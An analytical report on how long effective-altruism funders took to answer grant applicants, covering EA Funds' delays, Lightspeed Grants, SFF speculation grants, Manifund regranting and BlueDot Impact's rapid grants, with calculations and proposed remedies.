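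Ivanov took a serious risk by giving up income before he had a signed agreement. But the fund had many first-time applicants and could expect some to misread a hopeful email, as one of his critics accepted. Calling the January decision a rejection would have prevented the worst of the misunderstanding. Parikh later wrote that this would have been better, even if it had lowered Ivanov's chance of getting money.

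According to Barnes, the EAIF had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, then three, and by late that year only Barnes himself, part-time, with Parikh as acting chair. He would have been surprised if the fund had used more than a quarter of one full-time worker's hours over the previous three months, or about 40 hours a month. The EAIF received about 492 applications in 2023, or 41 a month, so it had roughly one hour for each.

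A shortage of evaluators accounts for less than a third of Ivanov's wait. Barnes finished his recommendation on day 41, and Ivanov published his complaint on day 140. Most of the remaining 99 days went on settling different terms, consulting lawyers, and waiting for someone to write to him. A second evaluator might have saved him two or three weeks. He would have gained more from someone with no evaluating duties who tracked his case and told him where it stood.

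### How Parikh counted the applications still open

Parikh replied to the complaints by posting response times for all the funds that EA Funds ran. The last column below is an added calculation of the mean response time the funds would have reported if they had answered nobody. It assumes that applications arrived at a steady rate and that the funds counted each open application as closed on the day of the calculation.

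| Applied in the last | Mean | Median | Mean if nobody had an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days | 45 days |

The first row is almost useless, because a fund that had done no work for a month could have published nearly the same figures. The 90-day row is more informative and suggests that many applicants got an answer within about three weeks. But Ivanov, who had applied 140 days earlier, wasn't in any of the three groups.

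Parikh warned that the 30-day figures were volatile because they included open applications. A reader asked whether he had treated these as if they closed that day. He didn't answer directly, but said that using only the open or only the resolved applications changed the results by 0 to 10 days. A ten-day change would be large, at half the 20-day median. He also counted withdrawn applications as decided on the day the applicant withdrew, though he thought excluding them would lower the averages by less than a day.

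He also reported scores from an anonymous feedback form. Applicants rated the overall process 4.67 out of 5, the processing time 4.58 and communication with evaluators 4.7. He didn't know what share of applicants had filled in the form, and those still waiting for a decision may not have done so.

The comments under Ivanov's post have the opposite bias, since a post with that title attracts people with grievances. At least four other applicants described long waits with EA Funds, and two of them also said their emails went unanswered. One had waited four months for the LTFF. Another got a decision in a little under three months, after the fund asked for information that was already in a very short application. Parikh replied that such information was often unclear, and that some grantees had taken weeks to answer short questions. One commenter reported good recent experiences with the EAIF.

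The scores and the complaints are compatible. Parikh himself said that a few very slow cases made the general experience much worse, and that missed emails and misunderstandings caused most of the bad cases.

### What the waiting cost

The evidence for these costs varies a good deal:

| Cost | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Ivanov turned away paying clients | His own account, with no amounts |
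| A safer job taken | No applicant in either dispute described this | Only argued |
| A project dropped | An EA Funds employee knew of several good projects that didn't happen because funders were too slow | An admission, without names or numbers |
| Repeated applications | Vincent van der Holst wrote of drafting a new one every six months | His own account, and due more to missing reasons than to delay |
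| Distress | Ivanov and another applicant described it, and Barnes knew of a couple of cases | Both sides agree that it happened |
| Lost trust | Several applicants said they no longer believed funders' dates or judgement | Their stated opinions, with no measured effect |

The admission about dropped projects is the most important entry, because a fund exists to make good projects happen. The employee added that he was more responsible than anybody else in some of these cases. Without numbers, it is impossible to say whether delays reduced the funds' impact by 1% or 20%.

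A slow decision might lead an applicant to take a safer job. A machine learning graduate who asks for $40,000 for six months of research would receive about $6,700 a month. If she has no other income, a two-month wait costs her a third of the grant's value, and a job offer becomes more attractive each week. Parikh was fairly sure that slowness caused only 0 to 5% of withdrawals, but EA Funds didn't record people's reasons. People who have found a job also have little reason to withdraw formally, and may turn down the grant when it arrives. EA Funds could have learned more by asking everyone who declined a grant what they were doing instead.

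The loss of trust is also hard to measure. One commenter automatically doubled any timeline an effective altruism organisation gave, treated the result as the minimum, and was still often disappointed. Van der Holst believed nobody had read his application carefully, because the feedback said his company's accounts weren't open although he had linked to them. Parikh denied making factual errors and said other managers had also reviewed the application. If van der Holst had trusted the fund, he might have seen this as a difference of opinion.

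Delays can also make grants more expensive for funders. One reader advised applicants to save 12 months of living expenses before applying, to expect each grant to use up six months of it, and to raise their requested budgets to cover the gap, perhaps by 30 or 40%. This is prudent for an individual, but if every grantee asked for 30% more, the same money would pay for about 23% fewer projects. The advice also doesn't help people who can't save a year's expenses, such as recent graduates, whom the LTFF particularly wanted to reach.

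### Were other funders faster?

Parikh was probably right that the LTFF was not slow compared with ordinary charitable funders. In Zhang's session, Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of traditional nonprofit fundraising, guessed that responding within two months was faster than 80% of foundations and other institutional funders, and that responding within one month was faster than about 95%. He estimated that applicants usually waited three to six months. He also had the impression that EA Funds was faster on average than Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview, with exceptions in both directions.

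Rowe's estimate is a guess, though an experienced fundraiser's. An EA Funds employee who later repeated it had checked it with a web search and by asking the chatbot GPT-4, but nobody in either dispute produced measured response times for foundations or government research councils. Ryan named the LTFF and SFF of earlier years, and Fast Grants, a programme for Covid research, as funders that had been quick, but he gave no figures.

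Funders with full-time staff could also be slow. Bergal wrote in Zhang's session that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were extremely short of capacity and that only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Habryka had heard from several Open Philanthropy grantees that it was struggling to answer them promptly.

Comparing only the number of days also makes the LTFF look slightly better than it should. University researchers usually draw a salary while a funder considers their proposal, and one academic said that their projects normally start in the academic year after the award, often six months or more later. Many LTFF applicants depended on the grant for their salary, so a two-month wait can harm them more than a six-month wait harms a professor.

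Ryan's main complaint was that the LTFF broke its own deadline. If, in 2023, EA Funds had promised a response within four months, it would have disappointed far fewer people, even with the same staff.

### Remedies that needed no extra staff

In August and September 2023, EA Funds replaced its commitments on response times with aims. It told applicants that it hoped to answer most of them in three weeks and all of them in two months, but that it was too busy to do so at the time. But Ivanov's automatic reply that October still told him to expect a decision by his deadline, and in March 2024 Parikh acknowledged that other parts of the site still gave 21 days as the usual time.

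A response-time target that the fund admits it is missing doesn't help applicants much. Commenters asked for percentiles of response times instead, as Ryan had in 2023. An applicant who hears nothing for two months would then know that hers is one of the slow cases, and the fund wouldn't have broken a promise.

The next improvement is to revise the expected decision date once a case starts to run late. Each missed date is a reason to make the next estimate longer. In the earlier example with ten applicants, the average wait is 55 days at the start, but applicants still waiting on day 35 wait another 160 days on average, because only the two slowest cases are left. A manager is likely to feel instead that an overdue application must be nearly finished, and to write that an answer will come in a few days. On 5 December, Parikh promised Ivanov an update within a few days, and 94 days later Ivanov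 still had no final decision. A message in December saying that legal questions might take until March would have been unwelcome, but it would have let Ivanov go on taking clients.

Funds can also tell applicants when to follow up. One commenter found it demoralising to work out how long to wait before contacting a grantmaker and what would happen if she got it wrong. An instruction such as "email us if you have heard nothing by 1 March" removes that worry, provided someone at the fund answers the email.

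Another reader proposed that someone at the fund check every two weeks on all applications older than about twice the median, or older than 90 to 95% of cases, to see whether they were stuck and whether the applicant had up-to-date information. Parikh replied that EA Funds already had a few processes like this, and that most long delays had unrelated causes, such as a complicated legal problem or a bug in the application-tracking software. The variety of causes is a good argument for reviewing cases by age, because the reviewer doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. The LTFF had more than 100 applications open at the time, so checking the oldest tenth for five minutes each would take about an hour every two weeks.

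Applicants can also partly protect themselves from delays. The academic suggested stating in the proposal that the project will start a fixed number of months after the fund confirms the grant. A therapist could then keep taking clients until the money was certain, and a researcher could wait until then to give notice at work. The clause doesn't burden the fund, but it doesn't help applicants who have no income while they wait.

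None of these measures would have sped up decisions, and even the simplest needed someone to maintain it. Parikh made a note to put some statistics on the website but wouldn't commit to it, because keeping them current can take a lot of work. The reader who had asked for them replied that an update every year or two would be enough.

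## Summer 2023: Lightspeed Grants and speculation grants

In June 2023 Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), launched Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme meant to decide faster. It was a single funding round run by his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn. Most applicants would get an answer around a fixed date. Those in a hurry could also ask for a quick grant, which one person could approve alone.

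In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) complained that application forms were needlessly complicated and that applicants could wait months for an answer, often without updates. This made small experiments slow. Someone who waits two months for money to test an idea for a month, and then two more for money to continue, spends four times as long waiting as testing.

He also blamed donors for playing what he called "donor-chicken". Suppose two donors would each pay the whole $100,000 that a new organisation needs, but each would rather the other paid. Both wait, and the organisation can't hire anyone. A donor could avoid this by giving to the LTFF, but would then see little of where the money went, especially since the fund had cut back its public reports.

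### A short form and a fixed date

The form was supposed to take one to two hours. Habryka knew that nervous applicants often spend much longer, so Lightcone held a video call every Thursday where people could fill it in and ask questions. One applicant thanked him for making the form so similar to the LTFF's. Habryka told another to apply anyway after they pointed out that individuals were asked to include payroll and self-employment taxes in their budgets, which alone could take more than two hours to work out.

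Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to the whole budget of $5 million. Individuals could apply without a charity's backing because Hack Club Bank would receive the money for them where necessary. About five evaluators would judge the applications. None of them took part in the SFF rounds before or after, so applying to both programmes gave a project two separate chances.

Applications opened on 7 June and closed on 6 July, and Lightcone promised answers in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. If decisions came on 6 August, someone who applied on the first day would wait 60 days and someone who applied on the last day would wait 31. Even on schedule, Lightspeed's ordinary track was slower than the LTFF's median of 29 days, but it told applicants roughly when to expect an answer.

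The evaluators used the S-Process, which SFF also uses. Each evaluator stated how valuable it would be to give each project various amounts of money, and each funder decided how much money each evaluator should direct. Software then worked out what every evaluator would fund alone and split the cost where their choices overlapped. If four evaluators each wanted to give the same organisation $1,000, the organisation got $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The software repeated this until almost nothing was left to return. This removes the reason for donor-chicken, since a donor who commits doesn't pay other people's share. But the software can't produce final amounts until all the evaluators enter their numbers and all the funders choose their budgets, so one busy evaluator or funder can delay every grant.

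Applicants who ticked a box for the quick track would hear back within 14 days of submitting. Lightspeed called these quick awards venture grants, but it used the people and budgets of SFF's existing speculation grants programme.

### How a speculation grant works

In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about 20 volunteers their own budgets for urgent grants, about $4 million in all. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) wrote on his computer science blog that he had received $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. The volunteers' tastes varied a lot. The grants listed in SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* include $190,000 for a Language Model Safety Fund, $30,000 for a children's mathematics circle in Oregon and $20,000 for a caving society.

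The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains the mechanism with an invented grantor, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000. The budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives the money. She reads an application from the Beta Institute, likes it and recommends $50,000. SFF makes the grant and reduces her budget to $150,000.

Some months later, the Beta Institute's application goes through an ordinary S-Process round. SFF subtracts the $50,000 from whatever the round recommends. If the evaluators want the institute to have $200,000, it gets another $150,000. If they want it to have only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

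The same round determines how much budget Alice gets back. The evaluators compare each dollar she granted with the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round. Suppose they think her $50,000 did as much good as 33,000 of those best dollars. Tallinn also sets a total for refilling all the grantors' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. In SFF's example, that total is three times the combined value, so Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If she is also an evaluator in the round, the software ignores her own scores when it values her grant.

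The first row below is SFF's example, and the others change one number at a time:

| Value of the $50,000 grant in best dollars | Multiplier | Alice gets back | Her new budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33,000 | 3 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| $33,000 | 1 | $33,000 | $183,000 |
| $10,000 | 3 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| $0 | 3 | $0 | $150,000 |

Alice's budget therefore depends on Tallinn's generosity as well as her own judgement. With a multiplier of 3, her budget grows if her grant is worth more than a third as much per dollar as the best grants in the round. With a multiplier of 1, even a very good grant can only just replace the money she spent.

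### Why it is quick, and who takes the risk

Speculation grants are quick because a single grantor can recommend one without the other grantors' agreement, and Tallinn has already set the money aside. A grantor can read an application on Tuesday and recommend the grant on Wednesday, though SFF expects them to tell the other grantors.

The careful evaluation still happens, but after the grant. SFF therefore requires applicants who request quick funding to provide more information than usual and to submit the full application for the later round.

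Alice loses part of her budget and some of her reputation if the evaluators disagree with her, whereas in an ordinary round a committee shares the blame for a bad grant. The money lost on her mistakes is still Tallinn's, not her own. SFF warns that a poorly rated grant can also hurt the grantee's reputation, so applicants take on some risk when they accept early money.

A reader of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* worried that this system would reward gambles. A project might have a 10% chance of looking better than every other speculation grant in the round, but do more harm than good on average because it could cause a disaster. If the software can't value a grant below zero, Alice loses no more from a disaster than from a harmless failure. If the project succeeds, her grant makes all the others look poor by comparison and she gets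 most of the money for refilling budgets. A grantor who only wanted a bigger budget might therefore fund the project.

The objection is right about the arithmetic, since SFF's published formula has no penalty for harm, but it is less clear that anyone behaves this way. Grantors can't spend the budget on themselves, and SFF tells them they are free to fund things that the later round probably won't value. A more ordinary danger is that the most optimistic grantor makes an honest mistake. If each of 40 grantors independently had a 3% chance of wrongly liking a harmful project, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of them would fund it. A good project that most people find odd benefits for the same reason, because only one grantor has to like it. An applicant from outside the usual networks may therefore do better in this system than at a fund where a single assigned evaluator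 decides.

### Promised and actual dates

When Habryka announced Lightspeed, one reader asked why anyone should believe its dates, given how often organisations in effective altruism had broken such promises. Habryka called this "a pretty fair criticism". He was quite confident about the start-of-August date, because the evaluation process depended on it. He also expected to meet the 14-day limit, but thought that doing so might mean rejecting a lot of applicants.

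| Step | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision | 14 days after submission | At least one applicant got an answer within a week. On 29 July, over 200 learned that the quick track had ended |
| Final decision | Around the start of August; applicants expected 6 August | The email of 29 July named 14 August. Habryka said most rejections went out on time and approvals were late |
| Payment after the full round | End of August, according to the same email | No published dates |

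Everyone who had asked for the quick track as well as the full round received the 29 July email. They learned from it that the time for venture grants was over and that any grant would now come from the round. The last applicants had submitted on 6 July, so their 14-day limit ended on 20 July, nine days before the email. People who applied on the first day received the email 38 days after their limit.

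Habryka later recalled that Lightcone had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant, and that the round's decisions came at the deadline or "maybe a week or two later". But some of the 200 probably waited well over two weeks to learn that nobody had picked their project. The email reads as if its recipients were learning this for the first time, and an email from the time is better evidence than a later memory. Habryka's recollection could still be right if the applicants had already received individual answers and the email was only a general notice.

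Habryka explained the late approvals while they were still pending. He had allowed about a week for the funders to decide how much to give and through which evaluators, and now thought it would take three. Tallinn was busy, and Habryka had no easy way to reach him. The number of applications had also led Habryka to make administrative mistakes, so some evaluators had to redo their numbers, which would have delayed the round by about four days anyway. The main problem was the wait for Tallinn, the round's donor, so more evaluators would not have solved it.

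One recipient of a quick grant learned within a week that it had been approved but still hadn't received the money two months later, because Lightcone hadn't finished the legal and financial arrangements for paying such grants. Habryka offered to advance money to anyone who needed it, and to tell applicants in the round how likely they were to be funded, which for some was above 95%. The recipient thought reliability mattered more than speed and suggested a permanent system of bridge loans to support people until their grants arrived. This would be cheap for a funder that later approves grants for nearly everyone it lends to, and it would have helped many LTFF grantees too.

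One applicant, who wanted to test wastewater for diseases in Nigeria, wrote months later that he had heard nothing after the July email. Habryka checked and found that Lightcone had emailed the applicant on 8 August, but the message had bounced. A programme's records can therefore show that it met its deadline when an applicant is still waiting for a reply. With about 600 applicants, somebody could have checked for bounced emails in a few minutes.

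Another applicant later thought that Lightspeed "got the basics right" in its communication, unlike the LTFF, although its decisions had taken longer than expected. This applicant cared more about how late an answer was than about the total wait.

### What the round cost

Lightspeed distributed about $10 million, twice its original budget, and the extra money allowed it to reverse some rejections. Each of the five evaluators received $20,000. Habryka estimated that the round also took around eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. He took no salary, but put the value of his time to the organisation at about $700,000 a year. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running such rounds.

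If that sum paid for one $10 million round, the running costs would be 5% of the grants. They would have been 10% if the round had given away only the planned $5 million, because reading the applications costs the same however much is granted.

Lightspeed used a lot of labour for a programme with such a short form. EA Funds paid its evaluators about $60 an hour at the time. At that rate, the $100,000 in fees would have bought about 1,670 hours, or just under three hours for each of the 600 applications. Eight months of staff time adds roughly two more hours per application. The LTFF had a little over three hours per application in total. This comparison is rough because nobody has published the hours that the Lightspeed evaluators actually worked, but Lightspeed doesn't seem to have found a way to judge projects with much less work. It paid for people's attention for a few weeks in summer,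 which the LTFF could rarely count on from part-time managers.

### Why there was no second round

Habryka had hoped for more rounds, and eventually to answer most applicants within two weeks. He later said that one of the main obstacles was a lack of money to run the programme, as distinct from money for the grants. Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy to help fund the running costs. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy replied after six months of delays that it wouldn't fund anything except LessWrong, and never asked what Lightspeed would cost.

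According to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. So the refusal was slightly less complete than Habryka remembered. The exit grant would have paid for about nine months of Lightspeed at $500,000 a year, but it also had to cover the rest of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong.

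Habryka didn't think the decision was crazy, because Tallinn was the programme's main funder and in a better position to pay for it. But Lightspeed's main purpose was to bring in donors besides Tallinn, so leaving him to cover the costs made it more dependent on him. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, replied that he also wanted more funders in the field. He regretted the lost time and energy and accepted much of the responsibility.

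Lightcone also faced an FTX lawsuit, which Habryka said didn't combine well with handing out millions of dollars. When someone asked under *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* whether the programme would run again, the answer was "Probably not", with a link to a prediction market that gave a second round a 30% chance by the end of 2024. No second round took place by then. Habryka returned to the idea in 2026 with Lightcone Commons (*The commons without the tragedy*), a platform that uses a revised S-Process and has now completed its first round.

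### How long SFF takes

SFF's ordinary rounds are much slower than its speculation grants. Someone at Manifund reported that SFF took about five months to decide on Manifund's application for up to $1.2 million, then granted $90,000. The writer thought SFF was unusually slow that year because it was changing its processes, and remembered waits of two to three months in earlier years. This is one applicant's experience, but SFF's 2026 calendar is no faster.

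In its answers to applicants for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that a round takes six to eight months. The main round closed to applications on 22 April, with recommendations due in September and payment by the end of the year. An organisation that applied on the last day could therefore expect to wait 132 to 161 days for a decision and up to 253 days for payment. One that applied a day later would go into the next round and, if that round keeps the same calendar, would get its decision in September 2027, more than 16 months after applying.

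SFF now holds one main round a year instead of two, so speculation grants matter more. By February 2025 SFF had about 40 speculation grantors with some $20 million between them, five times the original sum. A grant can come as little as a week after the request, and most organisations now receive the money within a month of approval.

But SFF sets no date by which a grantor has to decide. It tells applicants if they have received a speculation grant in time for the round, and grantors have until two weeks after the round's deadline to make one. An organisation that applied in October 2025 might have heard within a week, or might have heard nothing until 6 May 2026. Even then, an application without a grant hadn't been finally rejected, because a grantor could still choose it later. Lightspeed had used the same grantors but promised an answer within 14 days, which was harder to deliver but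 more useful to someone with a job offer.

SFF's programme is also less suited to individuals. Applicants need to be a charity or a company, or find a charity to receive the money for them. Established researchers can often find one, but a recent graduate who wants $40,000 may not know whom to ask.

### Speculation grants in 2025 and 2026

Speculation grants have become a way into the main round as well as a source of quick money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 announcement, an application needs one to be guaranteed consideration. Evaluators can also add applications directly but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. The volunteer speculation grantors therefore do most of the sorting before the round's evaluators start.

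This may explain why many speculation grants are small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 82 recommended projects that had received a speculation grant. About half got $40,000 or less, and about a quarter got $20,000 or less. The research programme PIBBSS, for example, received a speculation grant of $20,000 and then a recommendation of $1,014,000, nearly all of it conditional on raising money elsewhere. The speculation grant was about 2% of the recommended amount, which is too little to start on a million-dollar plan but enough to get the application read.

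SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Grantors paid out $6.15 million (18%) before the round ended. The other 82% followed the round's schedule or depended on matching donations.

The 2025 results also give a rough check on the grantors' judgement. Seven recommended projects had received more in speculation grants than the round's recommended amount. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $433,911 against a recommendation of $289,000. The seven differences add up to $0.59 million, about 9% of the speculation money that recommended projects had received by then. This figure may understate how much the grantors and evaluators disagreed. The seven projects account for the whole $0.59 million that SFF reports, so it apparently leaves out projects that got a speculation grant but no recommendation,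 which would be the clearest cases of disagreement.

Habryka, who helped design the programme, had become much more critical of SFF by 2026. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Austin Chen, Habryka complained that applicants had to enter information in several forms and explain why they needed money quickly even if they didn't, because the quick grant was the way into the round. Chen, a co-founder of Manifund who had recently applied, called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen, but thought the speculation grants came relatively quickly.

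Habryka's most serious complaint was that SFF had suddenly blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups. He said that about 25 organisations had expected this money, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He was planning a competing platform at the time. But if his account is right, grantors could act alone only within limits that SFF's managers could change at short notice, and organisations that had counted on money within weeks had to wait for the results of the annual round.

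## 2023 to 2026: individual regrantors and small fast grants

A speculation grantor can approve a grant alone, but a committee judges the choice some months later. In July 2023 Manifund, the funding platform that Austin Chen co-founded, launched a regranting programme without this committee review. The programme had about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and its 14 unpaid regrantors each had between $50,000 and $400,000 to give away. In an application for more money that month, Chen called funding in effective altruism "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial".

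The chair of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) assigns applications, but Manifund's regrantors find projects themselves, either through people they know or by browsing the proposals that anyone can post on the site. Each regrantor decides alone whether to fund a project, then publishes an explanation. No queue forms, because nobody spends time on proposals that no regrantor wants.

According to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, the grantee signs an agreement, and staff check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to its regrantors in most cases. It applies a stricter test when regrantors fund projects they advise, and generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

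### A six-week grant

One of the first regrants paid Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,530 for six weeks' work surveying the research on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some AI safety researchers hoped would explain how neural networks learn. He pitched the idea to Adam Gleave, who had supervised him as an intern in 2021 and still worked with him occasionally.

Manifund announced the programme around 8 July 2023, a few weeks after giving regrantors their budgets. On 15 July, Chen's newsletter *What we're funding (week 1)* featured Gleave's grant. So Gleave decided on the grant within a few weeks of receiving a budget.

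Gleave gave his full reasons on the project's page, *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*. He thought a good survey could save many people time, but he wasn't sure the theory would ever help with safety, and wrote that the grant was not an endorsement of the theory. He compared the salary, equivalent to $91,260 a year, with PhD stipends and with pay at safety organisations. He also disclosed his connection to the applicant. Chen thanked him for the explanation and approved the grant. After approval, Manifund moves the money to the grantee's account on its site, where the grantee can withdraw it.

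Manifund advertised that its 2025 programme could, when necessary, get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. In a review of another of its programmes, Manifund reported that most payments went smoothly but that problems with its payment processor delayed a few by four or five weeks.

In 2024 Farrugia-Roberts reported that his project had failed, because he had planned the survey but written hardly any of it. He had spent the six weeks on other things, including experiments that led to a paper and a tutorial on running research on Google's free chips. His main aim had been to fill a gap between two jobs, whereas Gleave was most excited by the survey and built his write-up around it.

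A published explanation can therefore be honest and still give only the regrantor's account of the grant. But anyone can compare Gleave's reasons with the result, which was rarely possible with LTFF grants after the fund cut back its reports.

### Why people agreed to be regrantors

Gleave had left the LTFF before he became a regrantor. In a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal cited him as an example of people who would rather choose their own projects and hours than commit to a fund every week. The LTFF asked for at least five hours a week, while Manifund's 2025 announcement suggests regrantors would ideally spend five hours or more a month.

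Fifteen people applied for budgets in the first week, and Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* later described a waitlist of qualified candidates and about one strong new application a week. The LTFF was struggling to hire at the time.

Regrantors were slow to give the money away. Ozzie Gooen, the former LTFF guest manager, warned at the launch that they might not spend much of it, and Chen replied that the pace was already slower than expected. A week later, Manifund had committed about $70,000 across six large grants, although regrantors had had their budgets for several weeks. To spend $2 million in six months, it needed to commit about that much every week. Chen guessed that regrantors were busy, that write-ups took a while, and that some were waiting for others to pay first.

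People proposed several remedies:

- A commenter under Bergal's post suggested a deposit of, say, $2,000 on a $100,000 budget, which regrantors would get back after granting half the money.
- Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, suggested giving them less time to spend their budgets, or a shared pot that the quickest could use first. He added that he had just returned from holiday and would start on his own grants that day.
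- Manifund held an evening workshop for writing up grants. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, it also gave an extra $50,000 each to Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who had been especially active.

A deadline or deposit gets regrantors to make grants, but it also rewards them for backing a mediocre project in the last week. Giving active regrantors larger budgets avoids this problem. But in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker expects each regrantor's grants to get worse fairly quickly, because people start with the few excellent projects they already know about. If he is right, recruiting another regrantor may be better than doubling a good one's budget.

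Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026. They made 146 grants, about half of them for $5,000 or less. Three people, one of them Chen, made 90 of these grants, while three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 made none. Those three may have withdrawn or never taken up their budgets, but the figures suggest that people still find it much easier to agree to be a regrantor than to make grants.

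By a rough calculation, regranting takes less labour per grant because regrantors can ignore applications they don't want to fund. If 13 regrantors each worked five hours a month, they would spend 975 hours over those 15 months, or just under seven hours on each of the 146 grants. The LTFF's estimated capacity in 2023 works out at about 11 hours per grant, because its managers also had to deal with some 600 applications that they didn't fund. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, since nobody has measured the regrantors' hours and the LTFF's average grant was more than twice as large.

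### No duty to answer

Regrantors on Manifund can ignore applications, whereas the LTFF owed every applicant a decision, even if it was often late and rarely came with a reason. A Manifund applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the 13 regrantors disliked the proposal or never opened it. If each regrantor independently read one proposal in ten, about a quarter of proposals would have no reader, and the share would be higher if they tended to open the same few.

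Applicants also can't easily follow up with regrantors. According to a moderator's note on one regrantor's profile, Manifund has asked people not to post funding requests there. This is fair to volunteers with demanding jobs, but applicants who don't know the regrantor can do little except wait.

Some applicants get more feedback than the LTFF would have given them. Becker left critical comments on several proposals, and other users can also comment and vote on projects. Anyone can read the criticism, including future employers, and Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

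Because regrantors are free to ignore proposals, Manifund's speed is also hard to compare with a fund's. Manifund's website describes turning grants around "in days instead of weeks", but that time is measured from when a regrantor takes an interest. Suppose our machine learning graduate posts her proposal on 1 March, a regrantor notices it on 20 May, and the money arrives on 27 May. By Manifund's measure the grant took a week, although she waited 87 days. An LTFF response time would have included the days before anyone opened her application.

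Whom regrantors reach depends on whom they know, a weakness the LTFF shared. A reader commented on the launch announcement that the group seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that it had basically no effect on what he funded. Rachel Weinberg, who built the site with Chen, agreed that geography mattered. She wrote that much of the unhappiness about funding came from how hard it was to get money without connections in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Manifund had recruited most of its regrantors.

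Personal ties also influenced the choice of regrantors. The donor nominated those with $400,000 to grant, while Manifund's team picked those with $50,000, including Chen and Weinberg themselves, who were married to each other. A reader objected that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that they needed to use their own product to improve it, and that the main donor had known in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad, but thought her grants were better than leaving the money in a bank account.

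Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and one more came from something he already knew privately. He thought $50,000 was too small a budget to prompt ideas such as "this great person should start that great organization". He was also meeting fewer people in person that year.

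But three of Becker's grantees asked for money only because he encouraged them to, so an application form would have missed them. One was Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his research. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Regrantors still miss people they never notice, and someone already looking for money has more reason to worry about that than about open funds missing people who never apply.

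### Better and worse regrants

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that works on singular learning theory. Jesse Hoogland posted its first proposal through the open call in the summer of 2023, when the group had no other funding and had applied to Lightspeed Grants and SFF. Weinberg offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, accepted the offer. Four regrantors eventually gave $143,200.

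Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if its regrants had been shares in a start-up, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting.

Manifund made this calculation while asking for donations, and it measures money raised rather than good done. It also attributes growth to the regrants that would probably have happened anyway. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote after joining Manifund's staff, Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without them. He says the regrants let Timaeus start several months earlier and gave it a public endorsement, which Hoogland believes helped with SFF.

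Richardson also picked three regrants that he thought fitted the programme badly:

- $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a benchmark whose details were confidential
- $250,000 from the head of the Center for AI Safety to one of the center's own projects
- $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast

He called his opinions low-confidence, and two of the three regrantors defended their grants. Chen noticed that such cases tended to be large grants to established organisations by a single, extremely busy regrantor. A regrantor with $200,000 and one free afternoon can make one large grant much more easily than twenty small ones. Regranting doesn't remove the shortage of expert time, which here favoured large grants to organisations, whereas rushed managers at the LTFF found it easier to fund individuals.

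A single regrantor can still be useful in an emergency. Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney, published its first major study in April 2026 and was out of money. Becker gave it $150,000 that month. He had funded its founder before, so he needed to do little research, and SFF's main round wasn't due to announce its recommendations until September. An equally good group that no regrantor knew of could have closed.

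### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers quick grants and still answers everyone who applies. It first tried the idea on its own students in 2024, offering them small reimbursements and aiming to reply within two working days (*Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*). The wider programme began in 2026. BlueDot Impact raised the limit to $10,000 in *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants*, and the limit has since doubled to $20,000.

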